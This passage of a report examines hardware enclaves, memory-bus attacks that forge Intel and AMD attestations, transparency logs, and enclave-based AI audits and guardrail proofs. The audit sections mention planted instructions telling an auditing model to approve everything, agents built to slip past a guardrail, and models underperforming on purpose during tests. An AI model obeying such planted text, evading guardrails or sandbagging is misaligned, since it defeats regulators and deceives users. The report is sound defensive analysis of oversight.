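Firmware version 10 receives s₁₀. It can hash this once more to get s₉, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₁₁, so old firmware can't sign as new firmware.

Shen and Qin's BadFuse attack extracted the seed itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, so requiring the latest firmware no longer helps. AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw was tolerable because an attestation would reveal old firmware, and the stolen seed removes that safeguard. A cautious verifier can still refuse all Milan chips, since AMD's certificates show which generation a chip belongs to.

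### Attacks on server memory

A server's memory modules are separate from its processor, so an enclave's encrypted data constantly cross the connection between them. Intel's early SGX, designed for PCs, encrypted each write differently and could detect when someone put old data back. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

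As a result, the same data at the same address now always look the same when encrypted. An observer can't read the data but can recognize values that recur. The processor also can't detect when it is reading an old copy instead of the latest data, because both decrypt correctly. Researchers call this missing guarantee *freshness*.

Exploiting these weaknesses requires a device on the memory connection. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, so only well-funded laboratories seemed able to carry out such attacks. Four attacks published since September 2025 have cut that cost to the price of a phone or less.

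Battering RAM and WireTap work on servers with older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM costs $50 and lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers recovered data from an SGX enclave and got AMD's secure processor to attest a backdoored virtual machine as genuine.

The WireTap attack extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on enclaves. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network, which then sent them the secret seed shared by its nodes. The bank's key service would likewise send keys to an attacker if it accepted a forged attestation.

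TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and extracted Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines. When a researcher said a year earlier that he had extracted SGX's root keys, Intel (2024) replied that the machines were out of date and wrongly configured. That reply doesn't apply to TEE.fail. The Ritual engineer reports that a forged TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

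TEE.fail also matters for monitors that run language models on GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs rely on the main processor's enclave as a trust anchor, so a forged processor attestation undermines the GPU check too. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, which let a language-model application with no enclave protection pass Nvidia's check.

On AMD processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's attestation keys are vulnerable to such attacks because SGX and TDX hold them in main memory. But Fabricked, Mior and BadFuse forge AMD's attestations without physical access to the machine, so AMD isn't clearly the safer choice.

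DDRop followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the parts at $159, excluding research and assembly. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once and can do the rest remotely. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

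On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's memory and left the victim running with its attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the hardware signed it. The memory attack depends on TDX's default memory mode. The optional mode, which adds a cryptographic integrity check, would protect the victim's memory but not prevent the false measurement, so an operator could still deceive the bank with that mode switched on.

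When TEE.fail came out, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. This offers customers limited reassurance, because an operator who copies data from its own machines has little reason to leave traces customers could find.

### What the chip makers promise about physical access

AMD said it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) said the attack did not change its position, which also excludes physical attacks. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM and WireTap in the same way, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

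In most clouds, one company owns the machines and runs the hypervisor. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's model trusts this company as the physical host but distrusts it as the hypervisor's operator. This division is reasonable if the bank is worried about a hacker who steals a cloud administrator's password, because the enclave keeps out the hacker and the guards keep out anyone who might tamper with the hardware. It works badly if the bank is worried about the company itself, which employs both the administrators and the guards.

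Many customers buy enclaves for that second purpose. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. Chuang and colleagues make a narrower criticism. They accept that the vendors designed server enclaves for data centres with a trusted operator, but point out that many applications use them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

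Buyers may not know about this exclusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, reported that more than a dozen organizations had made confusing, misleading or false assurances about enclaves. Meta was more careful about WhatsApp, telling the reporter that its extra protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from using forged attestations to impersonate its servers. It did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from them.

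The vendors sometimes release fixes for attacks outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack of this kind, for which the company released firmware updates in December 2025. AMD could fix the flaw because it was in firmware, but neither company can use an update to change how existing chips encrypt memory.

### Who houses the machines

How much these attacks matter to the bank depends on who can open the servers. If the AI company rents them from a large cloud provider, the company's employees can't reach the memory modules, and the provider has good reasons not to help them. The Ritual engineer lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data centre. An attacker there would have to bring in equipment and install it on a running system, so several people would probably know about it.

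But the AI company could buy a similar server, extract the attestation key in its own office and use it to impersonate one of the rented machines. A standard attestation proves that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. The guards therefore protect the bank only if the bank's software also checks that the attesting chip is in the guarded building.

That check does little if the AI company owns the data centre, just as it would not protect WhatsApp's users from Meta. If the bank housed the machines instead, it could open them to copy the model's weights or fake the search results. A third party's data centre suits both sides better, as long as neither can bribe or pressure its staff.

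De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as ways to reach a machine. The supplier and the country therefore matter too, especially when the adversaries are states.

### Patches, stronger memory and proof of location

Patches work well against most software flaws, as long as the verifier rejects unpatched machines. The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation, in which the chip maker withdraws the chip's certificate. This only works if someone knows about the theft, so the chip maker can't respond to an attacker who takes a key in private and uses it sparingly. The owner of an Intel server can also reset it to give it a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one, but someone with physical access could attack the new key the same way.

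Stronger memory encryption would address the cause. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not make this change through microcode, so customers would need new processors. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, describes waiting for such hardware as unrealistic. Software can partly compensate by storing changing values alongside the data, so that repeated data no longer look alike. One version, quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory needed. It would make secrets harder to recognize but would not provide freshness.

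*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. The chip pictured in the article is a Versal, which belongs to a different product line from the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Protecting the chip's surface would also leave the connection to separate memory modules exposed.

With no hardware fix available, much of the recent work aims to prove where a machine is or who owns it. In *TEE Anchor*'s prototype, a trusted organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it owns. The bank's software would check the attestation as usual, then confirm that the chip identifier in it has one of these certificates. A key stolen from a server in someone's office would fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the office server's identifier. The check adds about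 five milliseconds, and the organization can revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker.

Cloud providers already offer some evidence of this kind:

- **AMD's provider keys.** AMD can issue a signing key to a cloud provider registered with it, so that an attestation shows which provider's machine produced it. Other organizations can't readily get one.
- **Microsoft Azure.** Azure adds its own certificates to show that a machine is in its cloud. According to the Ritual engineer, the TDX measurement underneath covers Microsoft's software layer, and the customer's own measurements come through that layer.
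- **AWS Nitro.** AWS signs a single statement that covers both the software and its own role as operator. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.
- **Google Cloud.** The same engineer found no signature from Google tying an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP attestation to its buildings, though a binding for TDX was reportedly in progress. Confidential Space, a more restricted service, does provide statements signed by Google.

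Intel's version is the *Platform Ownership Endorsement*, which any owner of an Intel server could sign. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft internet standard from July, defines its format. The Ritual engineer wrote before mid-2026 that Intel had not yet shipped the tools, but *TEE Anchor* reports that they now come with Intel's attestation software. The endorsement covers only SGX and TDX.

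Other projects try to rely less on the owner's word. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre operator through a separate security chip or a virtual equivalent. This takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that attackers can target. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organizations, sends people to confirm which provider controls a particular machine. The Ritual engineer found that only this human check was in operation, and doubted that it could scale because a witness has to verify each processor. A visit also can't rule out later tampering.

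| Remedy | Available now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that appear in the attestation | Yes, from Intel and AMD | They can't repair memory encryption |
| Revocation of stolen keys | Yes | Someone has to discover the theft |
| Stronger memory integrity | As an option on some TDX servers | DDRop can still forge a measurement |
| Large encrypted memory with freshness | No | Needs new processors |
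| Signature from a cloud provider | Yes, from some providers | The provider's own insiders |
| Signature from any owner | Intel's tools are available; *TEE Anchor* is a prototype | The owner may be the adversary |
| Independent witnesses | On a small scale | Tampering after the visit |

Running the same search with several operators would make false results easier to catch, because even one honest operator's result would disagree with a false one. But it would also give more people a chance to read the chats. Suppose each of three operators independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised and can agree on a false answer is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one can leak the chats is almost 6%. Multi-party computation would avoid this trade-off, but it is still far too slow for large language models.

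## Certificate Transparency and what a tamper-evident log can prove

An attestation describes one machine at one moment. It can't show the bank which versions of the search program the AI company ran last month, or how often the key to its chats was handed out. Showing that requires a record, which the AI company would normally keep. A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard for the record keeper to change old entries without being caught. Google and Meta use such logs to publish enclave software, and Anthropic has one that records staff access to conversations. The longest-running large example is *Certificate Transparency*, a set of public logs of website certificates.

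### Why browsers demand logged certificates

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank's server and not an impostor's. The server presents a certificate, in which a company called a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. A careless or hacked authority may therefore give a stranger a certificate for the bank's domain. Without a log of issued certificates, browsers would accept it and the bank would probably never find out.

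Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, writes that false certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed. Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a program that downloads new log entries and checks them. Log engineers call such a program a monitor, though it reads only public data. A bank can use a monitor to look for certificates it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, stress that the logs do not prevent false certificates. The logs let victims find these certificates and have them revoked.

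Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes, so Chrome began requiring them to log the certificates they issued, in stages described in Google's *Certificate Transparency*. From January 2015, Chrome removed the special status of certificates that involved extra checks on the owner if they had not been logged. From June 2016, it rejected unlogged new certificates from Symantec, then a large authority. The rule now covers every public certificate issued after 30 April 2018.

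The browser looks for signed receipts from several logs. A receipt is only a log operator's promise to add the certificate soon. Since 15 June, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required an authority to log a preliminary version of each certificate before it issues the real one.

### A log of eight entries

Downloading a whole log is one way to check it, but phones and browsers can't do that for tens of millions of entries. A *Merkle tree* lets them check it with a few hashes. The log hashes each entry, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, is left at the top.

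Real logs typically use SHA-256, which gives 256-bit hashes. For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose eight certificates have two-digit hashes. To combine two hashes, we add three times the left one to seven times the right one and keep the last two digits. The first two hashes are 14 and 83, so 3 × 14 + 7 × 83 = 623 and their combined hash is 23.

```
                      42
                /            \
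            74                  60
          /    \              /    \
        23      15          72      92
       /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
      14  83  27  62      45  91  38  54
      #1  #2  #3  #4      #5  #6  #7  #8
```

The log operator signs a *tree head*, which states the number of entries (8) and the root (42).

Certificate 3 is the bank's. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the three hashes 62, 23 and 60. The bank already has the certificate, so it can compute the hash 27 itself and work upwards:

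- 3 × 27 + 7 × 62 = 515, so 15
- 3 × 23 + 7 × 15 = 174, so 74
- 3 × 74 + 7 × 60 = 642, so 42

The result matches the signed root. A certificate with the hash 28 would have led to 05 instead.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. When the log had six entries, its root was 26, from 3 × 74 + 7 × 72 = 726. Someone who saved that tree head now receives the hashes 74, 72 and 92. They can recompute the old root from 74 and 72, then use all three hashes to compute the new root, since 72 and 92 give 60, and 74 and 60 give 42. The same 74 and 72 went into both roots, so the first six entries are unchanged.

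With two-digit hashes, a dishonest operator could use trial and error to find other numbers that fit. Nobody knows a way to do this with SHA-256. Real logs also hash entries and pairs slightly differently, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The proof needs three hashes in a log of eight entries and 20 in a log of a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, by the formula Laurie and colleagues give.

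Even a one-bit error can permanently break a log. In June 2021, a bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Cert Spotter raised an alert because the root hash it computed from more than 65 million downloaded entries didn't match the signed one. The operator couldn't repair the log, since that would have required finding a certificate that matched the corrupted hash.

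### Two histories from one log

Both kinds of proof refer to a particular tree, and a dishonest operator can keep two. Suppose the operator is helping someone impersonate the bank. It puts the false certificate in one tree, which it shows to the victim, and a harmless certificate in the same place in the other, which it shows to the bank. Every proof is valid for both the victim and the bank, so they can detect the fraud only if someone compares the two roots. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

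A *witness* is an outside party that remembers the latest tree head it has seen from each log and signs a newer one only if a consistency proof connects the two. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys. The user's software rejects a tree head unless at least two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so a log operator can't get two conflicting histories accepted unless at least one witness cheats.

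Under a looser rule, where users accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, an operator could show one history to three witnesses and another to the other seven, and get enough signatures for both. To prevent this, Valsorda says the people who watch the log must see signatures from at least eight of the ten, which leaves at most two, too few for a second history.

The witnesses also have to be independent. One of Valsorda's three belongs to Geomys, the organization that runs the directory. Geomys could show two histories without an accomplice, because its own witness could sign both while each of the other two signed the one it was shown. Another is a Google test witness, which Transparency.dev tells people not to rely on. This setup is fine for a demonstration, but the bank would want a quorum that the AI company can't influence. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*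 reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. A single Google team is behind that network, which makes it less useful for checking on Google. Witnesses also don't read the entries, so they would sign a log full of malicious software as long as its history was consistent.

Certificate logs have produced conflicting histories. On 4 November, Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that one log had signed two tree heads, for 228,935 and 455,962 entries, that no consistency proof could connect. Ayer's software had kept the log's entries, so it could calculate the correct root for the smaller size, which differed from the signed root. Kurt Roeckx, who also collected tree heads, noticed that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier. Its servers had signed the wrong tree head a third of a second before signing one for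 454,600 entries.

TrustAsia, the operator, traced the fault to a stress test. Its engineers had cloned the live system and then mistakenly connected a test machine to the original, so some new entries went into the clone's database. Chrome retired the two affected logs. Websites could keep their certificates because each also carried receipts from other logs.

A 2017 case raised the question of whether to forgive such accidents. Venafi's log had signed a wrong tree head after restoring an old backup, and nine watchers received it within about two minutes. Ben Laurie argued for keeping the log if it could show that no certificate was missing. Ayer (2017) replied in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that every automatic checker would keep raising the alarm, and that a list of excused errors would complicate the whole system. A strict rule also helps the bank because an operator caught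 showing two histories can't excuse it as an accident.

*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (Ayer) counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four of the fatal failures involved inconsistent tree heads, all caused by mistakes in configuration or recovery. This is good evidence that watchers catch accidents. The evidence that they would catch a deliberate attack on one person is weaker, because the operator would show the false history only to that person, and browsers normally check receipts without asking for a proof.

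### Entries that nobody writes

None of these checks can reveal an entry that was never written. Certificate Transparency mostly avoids this problem because Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. A record of what a monitor read has no similar safeguard. The AI company's software can open one of the bank's chats without making an entry, and the log will still be consistent. Anthropic's log of staff views has this gap.

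A certificate can be missing from a log that issued a receipt for it, because the receipt is only a promise to add the certificate. This happened in six of the fatal failures on Ayer's list. Ayer recommends that operators send no receipt until they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry.

*Merkle Tree Certificates*, a new design, remove the promise by making an inclusion proof part of the certificate. Google (2026) is developing them with partners, mainly because quantum-resistant signatures would make ordinary certificates too large. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with about 1,000 websites behind Cloudflare and half the users of a test version of Chrome. During the trial, an ordinary certificate still backs each new one.

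The bank could get the same effect by making the decryption key depend on the log. A search of Tuesday's chats would then go like this:

1. The search enclave sends its attestation to the key service and asks for Tuesday's key.
2. The key service checks the attestation and submits a log entry with the program's measurement, a hash of the agreed questions and the date of the chats.
3. The log operator adds the entry, collects the witnesses' signatures and returns an inclusion proof.
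4. The key service checks the proof and the signatures, and only then sends the key.

If the AI company runs the key service, that service also needs an enclave and published code, so that the bank can confirm it waits for the proof. Google's Recorder system implements part of this design. Its phones require the approved programs to be in a public log, but individual uses of the data don't need an entry.

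The entry records the release of a key, not each time the chats are read. An enclave with Tuesday's key can read Tuesday's chats as often as its code allows. Separate keys for each chat would give a more detailed record, but would create perhaps 10,000 entries a day for a large customer. The scheme does not cover copies that were never encrypted with the key. Someone using a forged attestation would still get the key, but the release would leave an entry, and the bank might notice two releases for a day when it expected one.

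Making access depend on a log also means that a log outage stops the search. Ayer lists five outages that lasted several days. The key service could accept entries in any of several logs, but then the bank would have to watch all of them.

A public log might also reveal too much, such as when the AI company searched a particular bank's chats. Valsorda had a similar problem with email addresses. Anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches, so the directory uses a *verifiable random function* instead of an ordinary hash. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but anyone can check the result. The same method could hide the bank's name while still letting the bank find its entries. The bank would also have to check the dates on the witnesses' signatures, since an operator could hide a new entry by serving an old tree head.

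### Publishing enclave software

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor on the same principles. Developers use it to record their signatures on programs. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the purpose is to prevent anyone from making a signature and then hiding it. For enclaves, the verifier plays the browser's role and refuses any program that isn't in the log.

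According to Sigstore's *Releases*, Rekor's second version came out on 10 October 2025 and gained support for witnesses a month later. It uses a new log each year, which keeps each log to a manageable size. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore promises a year's notice before the first version stops taking entries.

The redesign removed Rekor's built-in search index, so auditors need a separate monitoring tool to find every program a company has signed. Rekor also doesn't store the accompanying attestations, so publishers have to keep them.

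### A standard for signed statements

The IETF's SCITT group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is extending the idea from software signatures to signed statements about many kinds of products. A company might sign a statement that a program passed a security review, register it with a log service, and get back a receipt that others can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design, which became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. Registration makes it hard for the company to deny or alter the statement later, but the statement could still be false.

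IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the group's document list, shows that much of the work is unfinished. The standard commands for using such a service are with the IETF's editors. The steering group will consider a receipt format for logs built on CCF, a framework that can run a log inside enclaves, on 17 December 2026. More than a dozen further drafts, none of them adopted by the group, propose formats for recording what AI agents do, including one for requests that a model refused.

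A receipt in one of these formats could show that a record of an agent's action existed and that nobody had changed it since. The agent's owner could still leave an action out of the log. To prevent that, the systems the agent acts on would have to require receipts, much as Chrome does for certificates. A payment service, for example, could reject any transfer without one.

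## Model audits run inside enclaves

An AI company could log a signed statement that its model had passed a safety test, but a bank whose staff use the model would still want to know whether an outsider had run the test and whether the company had seen the questions beforehand. The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret because a model trained on them would score too well. The company wants to keep the model's weights secret because they were expensive to produce and are easy to copy.

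The evaluator usually sends its questions through the company's API in plain text and relies on a promise that nobody will store them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep its questions private.

An enclave can hold secret material from both the evaluator and the company. Each checks the enclave's attestation, sends in its material encrypted, and gets back only what they both agreed to release.

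### Pilots with GPT-2 and Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its owners don't want to share, piloted an audit inside an enclave in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined AMD SEV-SNP with an Nvidia H100 GPU.

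Each side first uploaded a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the program. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read the institute's test program but not its dataset.

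A later pilot used a proprietary model and private test prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside bodies had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

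The tests ran on Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff then graded. AVERI therefore saw the full answers, as any API customer would, while Google was not supposed to see the prompts or the answers. The technical report does not give the model's scores.

The two sides may also want to hide parts of their code from each other, which makes it hard to agree on what the enclave will run. OpenMined's approach lets each side redact its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This didn't fully work for Gemini, because replacing Google's proprietary functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted that some code would remain uninspected.

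The pilot had two further gaps. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the builds use private signing keys, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would take collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker. But in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model, and attacks such as DDRop let whoever houses the machines break in without the chip maker's help. The pilot protects well against prompts accidentally entering Google's training data, but it would do much less against a company that set out to read them.

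OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the Gemini tests as the milestone the 2024 pilot did not reach, because both sides now had something to lose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outsiders query a private training dataset instead of a model.

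### A public certificate for a test score

In the Gemini pilots, the public has to take the evaluators' word for the results. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that publishes evidence anyone can check. It has three steps, each in its own enclave:

1. **Prepare.** The company may need a smaller version of its model that fits in the audit enclave. An enclave makes one by storing each weight with fewer bits (*quantization*) and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
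2. **Audit.** The evaluator and a regulator agree on a test. The evaluator sends the encrypted test to a fresh enclave and the company sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall score and publishes a certificate in a transparency log.
3. **Serve.** Another enclave fetches the certificate and loads the company's model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Users send it encrypted prompts, and it signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score.

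The certificate links the score to the hash of the model, the hash of the test code and data, and the measurement of the enclave's software. Readers can't recover the test questions from a hash, so they can't judge how good the questions were and have to rely on the regulator that approved them. In the paper's pseudocode, the enclave doesn't sign the score, which is published separately. A real system would have to sign it too, or someone could attach a different score to a valid certificate.

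The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight in AWS Nitro Enclaves. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). These enclaves had no GPU, and that made the test slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
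|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. But it doubled the cost, because Nitro reserves part of the machine for the host and the same job therefore needs a larger machine. The paper gives the total as 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU, but the prices it lists give that ratio for a CPU without an enclave, and about 48 with one. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the ratio to about five, and Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for the H100.

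The quantized model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a GPU. It gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 2.6% for the full-precision version. The two setups also had different context lengths, so quantization may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a company certifies the quantized version and sells the full-precision one, the certified score comes from a somewhat different model than the one it sells.

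### Yes-or-no questions about private files

Benchmarks measure how a model behaves, but a regulator might also want to know whether a company's code contains the safeguards described in its safety policy. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting a language model in an enclave to read the company's files and answer questions about them.

The regulator's AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones, such as whether any file limits the number of requests per user. The model in the enclave can list, search and read the company's files, but it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Ordinary code blocks anything else, so the regulator never receives an explanation.

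Each answer carries at most two bits, so a suggested budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits per session. Rowstron concludes that nobody could extract a 256-bit key this way. That holds for one session, but four could leak the whole key, so the company also has to limit the number of sessions.

Before the first question, the company commits to a list of hashes of all its files, so it can't change a file in response to what the regulator asks. The company and the enclave keep a running hash of their exchange, adding each request and reply much as the hardware adds each stage to a measurement. Both sign the running hash at each step, so neither can rewrite the record alone, and in a later dispute they can use it to establish exactly which files the model read.

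Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 published computer science projects, treating the code as private. For each project, the system had to decide whether the code implemented the paper, whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Audits took 20 to 85 minutes, and seven needed more than 40 narrow questions.

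The system did well on the first two questions. It answered "yes" 37 times out of 42, and when Rowstron inspected the five exceptions, those answers appeared to be right too. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong paper, all 42 answers became "no". The system also detected that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described query limits that the code did not yet have.

The other three questions don't depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same after the swap, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, apparently counting all 105 answers, and attributes the changes to borderline cases. A company that failed an audit on such a question could reasonably ask for another run.

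To check the system's answers, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to the code. The tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all on the last three questions. In one project, the system had rated the code complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. This is a weak test of accuracy because both systems used Gemini, the tool also received the first system's verdicts, and nobody checked every answer by hand.

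The experiment provides little evidence about secrecy. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so the prototype only imitated one, and it sent the files it read to a Gemini model on Google's servers. A small model could run inside the enclave instead, but Rowstron expects it to be a worse auditor.

A dishonest company could also plant instructions in its files telling the model to approve everything. The design doesn't prevent this, but relies on the signed record to preserve the planted text as evidence. Only the company can decrypt the detailed record, so a regulator would need the company's cooperation or a court order to find the text there. The regulator can also ask the model whether the files contain planted instructions, but the answer is unreliable if the model is already following them.

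### Proof that a safeguard ran

Many companies build AI agents on someone else's model and advertise a *guardrail*, a program that checks the agent's inputs, actions or replies. Users can't see whether it is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an open-source guardrail in an enclave and load the developer's private agent behind it. The enclave signs a hash of each message and reply along with the enclave's measurement, which covers the guardrail's code. Users can then check, without seeing how the agent works, that the published guardrail handled the reply.

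They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves and tried two guardrails. One used Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe content, and the other used Loki to check facts. Writing replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, and the paper reports an average of 34%. A typical reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

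In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply. But Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard found only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also study it and design an agent to get past it.

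The agent arrives after the hardware has taken its measurement, as did the settings that caused trouble in WhatsApp's system. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents made of text prompts. Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The attestation shows that the enclave's program was written to call that service, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model.

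The four systems hide different things:

| System | What the evaluator or user learns | Hidden from the evaluator or user | Hidden from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini pilots | The model's responses | Weights and some code | Test prompts and responses |
| Attestable Audits | A score, then signed replies | Weights | Test data, test code and users' prompts |
| Agentic Witnessing | One of four answers per question | Files and the model's reasoning | Nothing |
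| Proof-of-Guardrail | A reply, and that the guardrail handled it | The agent's design | Nothing |

### Whether customers get the audited model

The results of a test in an enclave apply only to the weights that the company loaded. The company could load a more cautious version than the one it sells, and the attestation would still be valid. In an audit like Rowstron's, it could provide a tidied copy of its code. A guardrail proof covers only one reply, so a developer could leave the guardrail off for users who never ask for proof.

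The *serve* step of Attestable Audits addresses this. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, had already built a longer chain of signed statements for a small image classifier on Intel SGX. Their enclaves sign statements that link the training data to the model, the model to its measured accuracy, and the model to each answer. Each signature took about 6 milliseconds. With a chain like this, the bank's software could refuse to send chats to any enclave that had not loaded the audited weights.

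The same weights can still behave differently in use. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about AVERI's proposed standards, points to system prompts (standing instructions from the company), sources the model consults and tools it can use. The certificate would have to cover these as well. A model may also underperform on purpose during testing, and matching hashes can't reveal that.

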